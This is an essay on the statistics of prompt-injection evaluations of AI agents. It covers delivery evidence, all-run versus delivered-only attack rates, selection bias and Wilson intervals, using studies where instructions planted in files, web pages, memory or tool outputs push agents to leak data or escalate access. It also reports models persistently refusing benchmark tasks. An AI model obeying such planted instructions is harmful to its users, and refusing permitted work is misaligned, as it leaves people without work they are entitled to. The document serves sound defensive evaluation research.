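If a run has no record, it is unknown whether the test condition reached the model, so the run should not be classed as undelivered. It stays out of the delivered-only rate, and someone should find out why the record is missing. In Scenario B the software fault is the cause, so the evaluators should fix it and rerun the scenario. They should keep the ten unconfirmed runs in Scenario C without rerunning them, because the assistant never opened the shared document.

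An unsafe run with no delivery record needs particular attention. If the assistant emails the spreadsheet but the saved requests do not contain the instruction, either the logging failed or the model sent the file for another reason. The office assistant had no such runs. A ledger with such runs should split its "delivery not confirmed" column into safe and unsafe runs.

The gate also has to run separately for each condition, because a defence can change what the agent reads. One defence that Shaw tested hides tools that the user's request does not seem to need, which might also keep the agent away from the planted content. Shaw reports the count of 41 out of 43 only for the undefended model. The missing count matters little here, because the attack success rate was 0% with and without the defence. But if the defended model's rate had been lower, readers could not have told whether the defence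 stopped the model from obeying the instruction or from seeing it.

### Kinds of delivery evidence

| Record | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software placed the payload | The setup worked | The agent never opens the item |
| The agent opened the item | The agent asked for the content | The tool returns only part of it |
| A marker appears in a tool's output | The marked passage came back | The harness shortens the output before passing it on |
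| A marker appears in the model's input | The marker was in the model's context | The instruction beside it has changed or gone |
| The agent took enough steps | The run lasted long enough | The agent took a different route |

Shaw's results list 43 of 43 payloads as "delivered" after the correction, meaning that the software had placed them. The model opened only 41, so only those 41 could pass a delivery gate.

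A record that the agent opened the file is better evidence that the payload reached the model, but it is still incomplete. Day and colleagues count a payload as reached once the agent opens its file. Their read tool returns 200 lines by default, so an agent can open a long file without receiving the end of it. When they moved the payload from the beginning to the end of a project's introductory file, the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file stayed at roughly 75% to 86%, but compliance in those sessions fell from 8% to 2%.

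Day and colleagues attribute this fall to the model having read enough by then to treat the text as ordinary documentation. They also write that agents generally saw both ends of long files. A differently formatted payload at the end of the file produced 20% compliance, so the end must have reached the model in at least a fifth of those sessions. Their explanation may well be right, but a log of opened files cannot rule out that some of the fall occurred because the text did not reach the model.

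Step counts are even weaker evidence that the test condition reached the model. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the payload at five different positions in the sequence of tool calls. In ten scenarios, the attack worked at the first position and at none of the later ones. The model may become more resistant as it works, or many runs may have ended before the payload came up.

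Agents also don't always call tools in the expected order. In one scenario, the only success came at the third position, after the agent called the affected tool out of sequence. Inferring delivery from the number of steps would have given the wrong result for this run. However, the paper also names a different scenario as the only one with a success at the third position. A delivery record for each run would show which account is correct.

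The strongest evidence that a test condition reached the model is the model's input. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) defines exposure as the first step at which the agent's context contains the planted tool output. The researchers replayed each recorded run up to that step, checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the logged one byte for byte, and then let the agent continue from there several times. This method needs only the prompt text, so it also works for models available only through a company's servers. Every continuation starts with the planted output in context, so none is wasted on a run that misses it.

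Other researchers guarantee delivery by design. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studies some attacks in which the agent must first save harmful content to a persistent file and later act on it. Where the first stage was unreliable, the researchers put the content in the file before the session began, which set that stage's success rate to 100%. This isolates the later response, but the result no longer includes the chance that the attack fails at the first stage. Pre-loading also guarantees only what the file contains, so evaluators still need a delivery record unless the harness always loads the file into the model's context, as it did for one type of instruction file in the study by Day and colleagues.

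A string search can also miss text that was delivered, for instance if a tool reformats it on the way to the model. Song, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GRAD*, ran an automatic string check on 94 attack runs and confirmed delivery in 87. Six of the seven failed checks were among the 37 runs in an office workspace. They list the seven runs as awaiting manual review, which is right because a failed match does not show that the text never arrived. None of the 94 attacks succeeded, so the success rate is 0% whether the denominator is 94 or 87.

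### Content that disappears after the agent opens it

A long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once. The harness may then drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If the office assistant reads the hidden instruction at step 5 and first has a reason to send email at step 40, the instruction may be gone by then. A gate that checks only whether the instruction ever arrived would still count the run as delivered. The script should also check that the payload is in the model's input when the unsafe action becomes possible.

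Summaries matter even more when one agent passes its work to another. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique random token in each payload and followed it through four stages. The token counts as exposed if it appears in any tool result, persisted if an agent writes it to shared memory, relayed if a second agent reads it there, and executed if it appears in an outgoing action such as a sent report.

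Exposure was 100% for all five models. Wang gives the base as 764 attacked runs, but 256 of those were clean controls with no payload, which leaves 508. The tasks made exposure very likely. In one scenario, for example, the user asks for a summary of the record that contains the payload. That is good test design, but exposure may be lower when agents can choose what to read. Wang also measured exposure from tool results rather than from the model's input, though the two were probably the same in a harness this simple.

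In one scenario, the first agent read a web page and saved a summary, and the second agent worked from that summary:

| Model in both roles | First agent exposed | Token reached second agent | Token in an outgoing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

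An evaluation of the second agent alone would have recorded 40 safe runs for the Claude models, although there is no sign that the second agent had anything to resist. GPT-5-mini would have had a success rate of 15%, but the token ended up in an outgoing action in all three runs where it reached the second agent. Three runs are far too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a delivery record has to name the agent that received the content.

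Finding a marker in a summary, or not finding it, doesn't establish whether the instruction survived. A summary can drop a random token and keep the gist of the instruction, or drop the instruction but keep the token as if it were a reference number. Wang describes the Claude summaries as free of the attack. But the study also counts an attack as successful only if the agent repeats the token, so an agent that acted on a paraphrased instruction without repeating it would count as safe. Evaluators who use markers should read at least a sample of the summaries in which the marker is missing.

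### Contact evidence and outcome categories in AgentS4D

AgentS4D, the study of 6,560 runs with the published ledger, has unusually detailed rules for delivery. Zhou and colleagues put the payload in one of six carriers in each of the 328 scenarios and decided in advance which record would confirm contact with it. The last column below counts the runs excluded from their narrower rate, which are the inconclusive runs and the safe runs without evidence of contact or defence.

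| Carrier | Record that confirms contact | Runs | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Delivery record for the message | 1,100 | 48 (4.4%) |
| Uploaded file | The agent opened, read, parsed, searched or converted it | 1,700 | 134 (7.9%) |
| Web page | A request for the page and its response | 1,380 | 269 (19.5%) |
| Add-on skill | The agent discovered, loaded, read or used the part with the payload | 1,040 | 128 (12.3%) |
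| Long-term memory | The agent retrieved or loaded the entry, or it appeared in the context | 740 | 30 (4.1%) |
| External tool service | The agent met the payload in a tool's description, settings, resources or results | 600 | 62 (10.3%) |

These records are not equally strong evidence that the test condition reached the model. A delivered user message is almost certainly in the model's context, but an agent that searches a file may see only the matching lines. Contact also varies a lot by carrier. Agents often skipped the web page, so its unsafe rate rises from 63.0% of all runs to 78.3% of runs with contact. For user messages, the rate rises from 73.2% to 76.5%. Web pages therefore look safer than user messages when all runs are counted, but more dangerous when only runs with contact are.

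After each run, software on the host machine, which the agent cannot reach, reads the session transcript, the changed files and the receipts from the simulated web and mail services. It assigns the run to the first of the ledger's five categories that fits, so no run is counted in more than one. The categories, in order, are unsafe (any prespecified sign of harm appears), inconclusive, safe with an explicit defence, safe with confirmed contact, and safe with neither.

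The study's three main rates use those categories differently:

| Category | Runs | All-run rate | Narrower rate | Safe-handling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 | Numerator and denominator | Numerator and denominator | Denominator |
| Safe, explicit defence | 356 | Denominator | Denominator | Numerator and denominator |
| Safe, contact confirmed | 1,072 | Denominator | Denominator | Numerator and denominator |
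| Safe, contact not confirmed | 543 | Denominator | Left out | Denominator |
| Inconclusive | 128 | Denominator | Left out | Left out |
| Result | 6,560 | 68.00% | 75.75% | 22.20% |

The last two rates add up to 97.95%, not 100%, because they have different denominators. The safe-handling rate is out of 6,432 runs, while the narrower rate is out of 5,889 because it excludes the 543 safe runs without confirmed contact. If both rates are calculated out of 6,432, 69.4% of runs were unsafe, 22.2% count as safe handling and the remaining 8.4% were safe without confirmed contact.

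The label "safe handling" also overstates what most of those runs show. In three quarters of them, the agent encountered the payload and nothing harmful happened, but the records contain no sign that it noticed a risk. Zhou and colleagues state that these runs are not evidence of an intentional defence.

Of the 543 runs, the records indicate that the agent bypassed the carrier in 489, and the contact status of the other 54 is unavailable. Counting all 54 as contacted would lower the narrower rate only from 75.75% to 75.06%.

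The unsafe runs are a larger source of uncertainty. The narrower rate, 75.75%, includes safe runs only if they show evidence of contact or defence, but it includes every unsafe run. It is therefore not quite the rate among runs where the test condition reached the model. Requiring confirmed contact for every run would exclude 31 of the explicit defences, leaving 1,397 safe runs. The rate would then be 76.2% if all 4,461 unsafe runs had confirmed contact, 74.2% if a tenth of them lacked it, and lower still if more did.

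The published ledger does not show how many of the unsafe runs involved contact with the payload. The closest figure comes from a separate analysis of the evidence at each stage of the unsafe runs, which found signs that the content entered the agent's context in about 60% of them. Counting only those unsafe runs as delivered would give a rate of about 66%. That is probably much too low, because the analysis was a rough diagnostic, and a missing label does not show that the agent never encountered the payload. Many of the signs of harm are also specific to the payload, such as planted secrets appearing in a document, and agents would rarely produce them by accident. In the study of planted instructions described earlier, the bad behaviour occurred in only 0.2% of the runs that the text never reached. The delivered-only rate for AgentS4D is therefore probably close to 75%, but the study would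 be stronger if it applied the same contact test to safe and unsafe runs.

### Delivered content can still be a poor test

Confirming that the content reached the model does not show that it could have persuaded any model to misbehave, as Song and colleagues point out about their own results. In a second set of 70 attack runs, they verified delivery every time, and one attack succeeded. The model may be robust or the attacks may be weak, and the delivery record is consistent with both explanations.

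In one of Wang's scenarios, the payload asked the agent to raise its own access level before taking a harmful action. The payload succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs, even though the token arrived every time. GPT-4o-mini did not comply in any of its 28 runs of this scenario, but it complied in all 28 of the runs listed for the other three scenarios. Wang attributes the low rate mostly to the payload's overtly hostile design, not to real resistance.

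Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the form in which its content arrives. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14,560 attacks through 16 kinds of content, each both as plain text and as a file. Attacks through one kind never succeeded as text but succeeded in 25.5% of 455 runs as a file. The paper's rule-based grader gives a separate label to the 21.6% of runs in which the payload reached the model but produced neither full or partial compliance nor an explicit refusal. The overall delivery rate is higher, because successful attacks also reached the model, as presumably did many that ended in a refusal. Ying and colleagues recommend reviewing the runs with this label, which seems sensible, since a reader may find signs of influence that fixed rules miss.

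The surroundings can also reveal the test. Day and colleagues warn that a routine command will list planted files as new if evaluators have not recorded them in the project's version history. They saw this affect the order of the agent's actions but did not measure its effect on the success rate. They also found that a security notice elsewhere in the project cut the success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%.

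Finally, a model can receive a task and never engage with it. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from tests of nine models on cybersecurity puzzles. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and nearly all of the model's messages in them were refusals, typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. These attempts were counted as failures in the pass rate. In a safety test, runs like these could pass a check that the test condition reached the model and then count as safe, so evaluators also need a control showing that the scenario can produce the unsafe outcome.

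## Rates over all runs and rates over delivered runs

In the office assistant's Scenario C, the all-run rate is 12% and the delivered-only rate is 20%. The all-run rate equals the delivered-only rate multiplied by the share of runs delivered, which is 30 of 50, or 60%.

### The product identity

Let N be the number of scheduled runs, D the number of delivered runs and S the number of unsafe runs. If every unsafe run is also a delivered run, then

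S/N = D/N × S/D.

The unsafe rate over all runs equals the share of runs delivered times the unsafe rate among delivered runs. The number of delivered runs, D, cancels in this product, so the identity requires no assumption about the model.

It stops being exact when some runs are unsafe without confirmed delivery. Write d for the share delivered, r_d for the unsafe rate among delivered runs and r_u for the unsafe rate among all other runs. Then

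all-run rate = d × r_d + (1 − d) × r_u.

In the study of 33,814 runs with planted instructions, the first term (53.4% × 20.4%) is 10.9 percentage points and the second (46.6% × 0.2%) is 0.1, so the simple product is close enough. A large second term means either that the model misbehaves without the payload or that the delivery records are incomplete.

Different combinations of delivery rate and obedience rate can produce the same all-run rate. Scenario C's 12% would also result if the instruction arrived in every run and the assistant obeyed it in 12% of them, or if it arrived in 15% of runs and the assistant obeyed it in 80% of those.

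Day and colleagues, who planted instructions in open-source projects, report both factors, which they call reachability and compliance. In their folder-depth test, reachability accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success between the second and third levels. They also compared projects by how modular their code was, with the payload at the top of each project's introductory file. The success rate fell from 44.0% in the least modular group to 26.5% in the most modular. Reachability fell only slightly, from 92.1% to 86.0%, while compliance dropped from 47.6% to 30.6%. They recommend publishing the two factors separately because each calls for a different defence. For example, requiring a person to approve every command stops an agent from acting on a payload but doesn't keep the payload out of its context.

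### Net and effective rates in MetaPI

In *MetaPI*, Wang and colleagues convert existing tests of agents' abilities into tests of hidden instructions. They record a normal run, choose a piece of outside content that the agent read during it, and write an attack for that position. Then they start the agent again from the beginning, with or without a defence. The new run may take a different route and never reach the chosen position, so they publish two rates:

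net rate = S/N

effective rate = S/(N − U)

S is the number of successful attacks, N the number of attacks, and U the number confirmed never to have reached their position. (In the worst-case bounds for errored runs, U stood for unsafe runs.)

The effective rate resembles a delivered-only rate but treats runs with unknown status differently. A delivery gate excludes them because it requires records that confirm delivery. *MetaPI* removes a run only if its records confirm that the agent never reached the position, so runs with unknown status stay in the denominator as failed attacks. In Scenario C, the assistant never opened the shared document in ten runs, and ten others errored. If the records don't show whether the instruction arrived before those errors, U is 10 and the effective rate is 6/40, or 15%, which lies between the all-run rate of 12% and the delivered-only rate of 20%. Attacks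 that a defence deletes or blocks after the agent reaches them also stay in the denominator, which makes sense because the defence is meant to stop them.

These results come from three of the converted tests. AppWorld covers personal-assistant tasks, VitaBench customer service and Terminal-Bench command-line work:

| Test | Defence | Net rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | PromptArmor | 17/48 = 35.4% | 17/48 = 35.4% |
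| AppWorld | MELON | 17/48 = 35.4% | 17/38 = 44.7% |
| VitaBench | DRIFT | 16/85 = 18.8% | 16/76 = 21.1% |
| VitaBench | Meta-SecAlign | 10/85 = 11.8% | 10/28 = 35.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | CaMeL | 0/45 = 0% | 0/0, undefined |

PromptArmor and MELON have the same net rate, but the agent reached all 48 positions with PromptArmor and 38 with MELON. MELON aborts runs it flags as suspicious, which may partly explain the difference.

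Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, shows a larger change. It has the lowest net rate of the seven defences tested on VitaBench, at 11.8%, but only the fifth-lowest effective rate. It reached the attack in only 28 of 85 cases. Its average task score without any attack was 13.6%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended agent, though Wang and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable because Meta-SecAlign runs on a different and much smaller model. Its low net rate is probably due in large part to the agent seldom getting far enough into a task to meet the attack.

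CaMeL has one model write a complete program from the user's request before it sees any outside content. On Terminal-Bench, no attack reached its position, and the agent scored zero on the tasks even without an attack. The net rate of 0% is correct but gives no information about resistance. The effective rate is left undefined because its denominator, N − U, is zero. On AppWorld, CaMeL's effective rate is 0/20, but the model may not have seen the payload in all 20 cases, because Wang and colleagues' connection between CaMeL and the test can pass on an unmodified copy of a tool's response.

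### Five positions for the same payload

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* is a good example of how the two rates differ, and it has few enough runs to recount by hand. The study ran each of 20 office scenarios once per payload position. Each scenario has a normal sequence of tools, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the comparison model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. Both are too old for the results to indicate how robust current models are.

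The study sorted GPT-4o-mini's runs by whether the agent followed the payload, encountered it without following it ("resisted"), or never encountered it:

| Position | Followed | Resisted | Never encountered | Share delivered | Delivered-only rate | All-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 90% | 12/18 = 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 35% | 4/7 = 57% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 35% | 2/7 = 29% | 10% |
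| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 0/4 = 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 5% | 0/1 = 0% | 0% |

The paper points out that the products of the two factors exactly match the measured all-run rates. The match is guaranteed because every run that followed the payload also counts as an encounter.

Over all runs, the attack's success rate falls by two thirds when the payload moves from the first tool to the second. Over delivered runs, it falls only from 67% to 57%, and with just seven delivered runs at the second position, that difference could easily be chance. Most of the drop in the all-run rate occurred because the agent answered the user before calling the second tool. For example, when asked about this week's meetings, it read the calendar and replied without looking up the contacts, which contained the payload.

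The study's four file scenarios support this reading. The agent usually has to open a file to summarise it, so it often reaches the second tool. The attack succeeded at the second position in three of these scenarios and at the first in two. The second position might therefore be about as dangerous as the first for an agent with longer tasks.

The all-run rate halves again between the second and third positions, but for a different reason. Fewer of the delivered runs followed the payload, with four of seven doing so at the second position and two of seven at the third. In one passage, the paper attributes the declines after the second position to agents that never encountered the payload, but that cannot explain this decline because 13 runs missed the payload at each position. With so few delivered runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

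Elsewhere the paper discusses a decline in compliance and suggests that, after two normal tool outputs, the model has a firmer idea of its task and treats the payload as noise. It also acknowledges that runs that reach the third tool may come from a different mix of tasks.

The paper advises screening at least the first tool's output, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks (67%) occurred there. The delivered-only rate at the first position is also 12/18, but that 18 is the number of runs that encountered the payload, not the number of successes. The share of successes at the first position depends on how often the agent reaches the later positions, so it would probably be lower in a test with longer tasks.

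### Positions that no task reaches

The zeros at positions four and five have a simpler cause, which is that each of the 20 scenarios has exactly three tools in its normal sequence. The study's formula adds the payload to the output of the tool at the chosen position, so an agent could encounter it at position four or five only by making extra calls.

The paper reports that the agent encountered the payload in four runs at position four and one at position five, and resisted every time. It describes this as 100% resistance and an additional safety margin. But it also gives the probability of missing the payload at these positions as 1 "by construction", which would rule out all five encounters. If the payload was never delivered there, the delivered-only rates are 0/0 and undefined, as for CaMeL on Terminal-Bench. Even if the five encounters were real, one run at position five is almost no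 evidence of how often the agent resists there.

The confusion arises because the study inferred encounters from the number of tool calls. A run counted as "never encountered" if the agent made fewer calls than the payload's position. It counted as "resisted" if the agent made at least that many calls without following the payload. This method is reliable only if the agent calls the tools in order.

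In the scenario with the out-of-sequence call, the agent skipped ahead to the payload at position three and followed its instruction. It received the payload on its second call according to the paper's limitations section and on its first according to the results, so it needed fewer than three calls either way. The paper correctly counts this run as an encounter, since the agent could hardly have followed an instruction it had not seen.

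A safe run has no such clue. If an agent skipped ahead in the same way but ignored the payload, the run would be classed as "never encountered" because of its step count. Corrections of this kind therefore add unsafe runs to the delivered group but leave out similar safe runs, which inflates the delivered-only rate. Step counts can also cause the opposite error. An agent that calls the first tool three times has made enough calls to be counted as resisting a payload in the third tool, even though it never saw that payload.

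The paper calls the out-of-order call a minor threat because it affects 1 of 460 runs. But the inspection that found it covered the traces of the first study, which had 120 runs, and the affected run is one of only two successes at position three. The paper also describes a software bug that kept the payload from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position. A step count cannot detect such a bug, because the agent makes its calls as usual.

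### Claude Haiku's zero

Claude Haiku never followed the payload at any position. At the first position, it answered the user directly without calling a tool in 9 of the 20 runs, so the payload cannot have reached it in those runs. The rate over delivered runs is therefore 0 out of at most 11, not 0 out of 20.

The later positions provide even less evidence. Across all 120 runs, including 20 without a payload, Haiku made two or more tool calls in only 18, so, judging by step counts, at most 18 of the 80 runs at positions two to five could have reached the payload.

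The paper's prediction that Haiku's rate would "collapse toward" GPT-4o-mini's 60% if Haiku had to use tools is too strong. If Haiku followed delivered payloads two thirds of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did, the chance of eleven safe runs in a row would be about 1 in 177,000. So Haiku was very probably more resistant than GPT-4o-mini in this test, provided the payload arrived in most of the eleven runs.

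In the paper's main example of resistance, Haiku calls a tool named audit_system and reports that the audit is complete. But the paper's list of scenarios gives a different first tool for that task, so it's unclear whether the output Haiku received contained the payload.

### When requiring exposure reverses a comparison

Dividing by delivered runs can also change which of two conditions looks worse. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) analysed 15,960 attack runs from ActBench, a collection of agent safety tests. It compared service carriers with local carriers of harmful content. Service carriers are responses from simulated online services that the agent queries. Local carriers are files in the agent's workspace, its stored memory and the descriptions of its tools. A script searched each transcript for the first message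 containing the injected text or a fragment of it.

| | Service carriers | Local carriers |
|---|---|---|
| All attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Unsafe, all runs | 7,810 (57.9%) | 1,389 (56.5%) |
| Exposure located | 13,048 (96.7%) | 1,705 (69.3%) |
| Unsafe, exposure located | 7,629 (58.5%) | 1,122 (65.8%) |
| Unsafe, exposure not located | 181 of 452 (40.0%) | 267 of 755 (35.4%) |

Over all runs, the rate is 1.4 percentage points higher for service carriers than for local carriers. Over only the runs where the search located an exposure, it is more than 7 points higher for local carriers, mainly because the search found no exposure in almost a third of the local-carrier runs.

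The simple product does not match the all-run rate in these data. For local carriers, multiplying 69.3% by 65.8% gives 45.6%, almost 11 points below the all-run rate. The difference comes from the 267 runs that were unsafe although the script found no exposure. The script probably missed many real exposures, because 35% to 40% of the runs in which it found none were unsafe, compared with 0.2% of the runs that the payload never reached in the study of planted instructions.

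It also used different standards for the two carriers. For services, it could match any fragment of the altered field, including text the attack had left unchanged. For local carriers, it searched only for the changed passages. The measured exposure share is therefore probably too high for services and too low for local carriers.

Among the local runs without a located exposure, 488 were safe. If the payload did reach the agent in every unsafe run, local carriers would still have the higher delivered-only rate unless the payload also reached the agent in at least 381 of those 488 runs. The records are not enough to determine whether it did.

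Pakhomov and Nijkamp declared the comparison impossible to evaluate. Before looking at any outcomes, they had required the script to locate exposure in at least 70% of the runs for each carrier, and local carriers fell 17 runs short. The tasks and attack methods also differed between carriers. After adjustment for both, the odds of an unsafe outcome were 1.15 times as high for services as for local carriers, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Neither ordering is good evidence that one carrier is more dangerous.

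### Why delivered runs may not be comparable

Better logging would have solved much of the problem with the carriers. But delivered-only rates have another problem, even with perfect delivery records. Delivery happens after the run starts, so it can depend on what the evaluators are comparing.

Social scientists face this problem when they use manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether participants noticed or understood the material they received. Researchers often drop participants who fail. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had done so. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but dropping participants undoes this if the material affects who passes.

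In an evaluation, the model or the defence corresponds to the material, and delivery corresponds to the check. Suppose a model begins half of its 100 runs with wary remarks about untrusted files and the other half without any such concern. Once it reads the hidden instruction, it obeys in 10% of the wary runs and 40% of the others. It always opens the document, so its rate is 25% both over all runs and over delivered runs.

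A second model behaves identically, except that it leaves the document closed whenever it is wary. All 20 of its unsafe runs are among the 50 in which it opened the document, so its all-run rate is 20% and its delivered-only rate is 40%. It does less harm than the first model and responds to the instruction in the same way, but the delivered-only rate makes it look much worse because the denominator excludes the runs in which it was wary, which were the safest.

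The problem would remain even if the models received the instruction in equal shares of runs. A third model might skip the document only when it is not wary, perhaps because it is rushing to answer. It would also receive the instruction in 50 runs, but its delivered-only rate would be 10%. Aronow and colleagues prove that, in general, equal failure rates do not justify dropping the participants who fail, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

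They also repeated a survey about support for a nuclear strike, in which the original researchers had dropped everyone who failed the check. Participants read that nuclear weapons were as likely to succeed as conventional ones, moderately more likely, or much more likely. Without the people who failed, approval rose at each step. With everyone included, approval was nearly the same in the "moderately more" and "much more" groups, because some participants had mistaken a moderate difference for a large one. Keeping everyone strengthened the original study's main conclusion, that the public has no firm objection to using nuclear weapons.

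Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Of the 75 experimental studies they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 35 had adjusted for, or selected on, something measured after the treatment. About a quarter of the 75 had dropped cases or analysed only a subset on that basis.

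Coppock (2019) discusses a closely related case in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from non-Latino white names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the answers were. Friendliness can't be measured when an official didn't reply, and the officials who reply to one kind of name may differ from those who reply to the other. Similarly, a run without the payload contains no decision about whether to obey it, and the runs that do contain one can differ from model to model.

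### How much the bias could matter

The injection-depth study contains a likely example. In all four deletion scenarios, Haiku called no tool at the first position. Its answers declined the task, mentioned missing permissions or recommended manual steps. This caution kept it from reaching the payload, so none of its 11 delivered runs came from a deletion scenario, compared with 3 of GPT-4o-mini's 18.

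Aronow and colleagues provide bounds for the cases that would pass the check under every condition, which here are the scenarios in which both models receive the payload. GPT-4o-mini received it in 90% of its runs, and Haiku did not receive it in 45%. Up to half (45/90) of GPT-4o-mini's 18 delivered runs may therefore come from scenarios in which Haiku received nothing. Twelve of the 18 runs were unsafe. Removing nine unsafe runs gives an unsafe rate of 3/9, or 33%, while removing the six safe runs and three unsafe ones gives 9/9, or 100%. Haiku's rate is 0% whichever runs are removed.

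Both models ran the same 20 scenarios, so they can be compared directly on those where both called a tool. The published results by category and scenario imply that there were ten of these. GPT-4o-mini followed the payload in between five and eight of the ten, and Haiku in none. The difference in caution therefore does not explain away Haiku's advantage, although doubts about the step counts remain. The comparison also assumes that each model would do roughly the same thing if it ran again, since there was only one run per scenario.

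Evaluators have one advantage over survey researchers. A participant who fails a manipulation check may still have absorbed part of the material, whereas a payload that never enters the context cannot influence the model. If the evaluators also run the scenario without the payload, they can estimate its effect among delivered runs as

(all-run rate with payload − all-run rate without payload) ÷ share delivered.

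For GPT-4o-mini at the first position, this is (60% − 0%) ÷ 90%, or 67%, the same as the delivered-only rate. So within one cell, a delivered-only rate can be a valid measure of the payload's causal effect in the runs where that model would receive it. Another model's rate can be equally valid but describe a different set of runs.

### Using both rates

Evaluators can respond to these objections by publishing both rates and using each for the question it fits. This is better than publishing either alone, and it takes almost no extra work once a run ledger exists. However, the two rates support different comparisons. The all-run rate includes every scheduled run, so when two models run the same scenarios equally often, a difference between their all-run rates is a difference in how often harm occurred under the test's conditions. A difference between their delivered-only rates may also reflect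 how each model's behavior affected which runs were counted.

The all-run rate is therefore the safer default for ranking models or defences, but an agent can score well on it by doing very little. CaMeL, for example, had a net rate of 0% on Terminal-Bench but completed none of the tasks. Evaluations should report the all-run rate alongside the success rate on ordinary tasks. The rate also depends on the design of the test, since an attack on a fourth tool can look harmless if the tasks use only three.

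A developer who wants to compare how models respond to a payload can reduce the bias by first running every scenario without the payload and recording which documents each model opens. Aronow and colleagues note that dropping participants is safe if the check comes before the treatment. In surveys, early questions can change participants' reactions to what follows, a problem Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A model that starts each run with an empty context and no stored memory avoids this problem because it carries nothing over from earlier runs.

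They can then keep only the scenarios in which all the models reliably open the relevant document, and use the same selection for every model. Nearly all runs should then deliver the payload, so the two rates should be almost equal. However, the comparison no longer covers the scenarios in which a cautious model would have avoided the document, so the all-run rate over the full set still belongs in the table.

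## Wilson intervals for each cell

Whichever denominator evaluators choose, the rate comes from a limited number of runs. The office assistant obeyed the hidden instruction in 6 of its 30 delivered runs in Scenario C, and another 30 delivered runs might easily give 4 or 9. A confidence interval is a range of values for the *true rate*, the rate the cell would approach if the evaluators kept running it forever.

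### What 95% means

A 95% confidence level means that if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Nobody can tell from the data whether a particular interval does. People often read the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies inside the interval they calculated. Only a Bayesian interval supports that reading, and it needs an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

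A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate. Coverage can fall well below the nominal 95%, and it varies with the true rate and the number of runs.

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI labs usually plot error bars of one standard error on each side of the score, rather than 95% intervals. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between repeated experiments, and bars of that length contain the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% bar is roughly twice as long, so a chart needs a label identifying which kind it shows.

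### Deriving the interval

Suppose a cell has true rate p and the evaluators make n independent runs. The observed rate, p̂, varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). If its distribution is close to a bell curve, p̂ lands within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. The statistician Edwin B. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, turned this around. His interval contains every candidate rate p that satisfies

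|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1−p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Scenario C, with p̂ = 20% and n = 30, a few candidates show where the ends must lie:

| Candidate p | Distance from 20% | Largest distance allowed | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11 points | 10.2 points | No |
| 10% | 10 points | 10.7 points | Yes |
| 37% | 17 points | 17.3 points | Yes |
| 38% | 18 points | 17.4 points | No |

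Squaring both sides of the condition and collecting the terms gives the exact ends:

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0.

This is a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the limits of the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For Scenario C, the formula gives 9.5% to 37.3%. For Scenario A, with 46 unsafe runs out of 48 delivered, it gives 86.0% to 98.8%.

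The interval for A extends almost 10 points below the observed 95.8% but only 3 points above it. This is because the midpoint of a Wilson interval is the rate the cell would have had with about 1.92 more unsafe runs and 1.92 more safe ones, which is closer to 50% than the observed rate. The asymmetry makes sense for a rate near 100%, because the true rate has much more room to be lower than higher.

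The textbook alternative, the *normal interval*, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n). It uses one standard deviation, calculated at the observed rate, instead of a separate one for each candidate rate. For Scenario A it runs from 90.2% to 101.5%.

### Zero unsafe runs

Many cells in a safety table have no unsafe runs. With p̂ = 0 the condition becomes p ≤ z√(p(1−p)/n), which simplifies to

p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

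When a cell's count is zero, the lower limit of its 95% Wilson interval is zero and the upper limit depends only on the number of runs. The upper limit is 16.1% for 0/20, 49.0% for 0/4 and 79.3% for 0/1.

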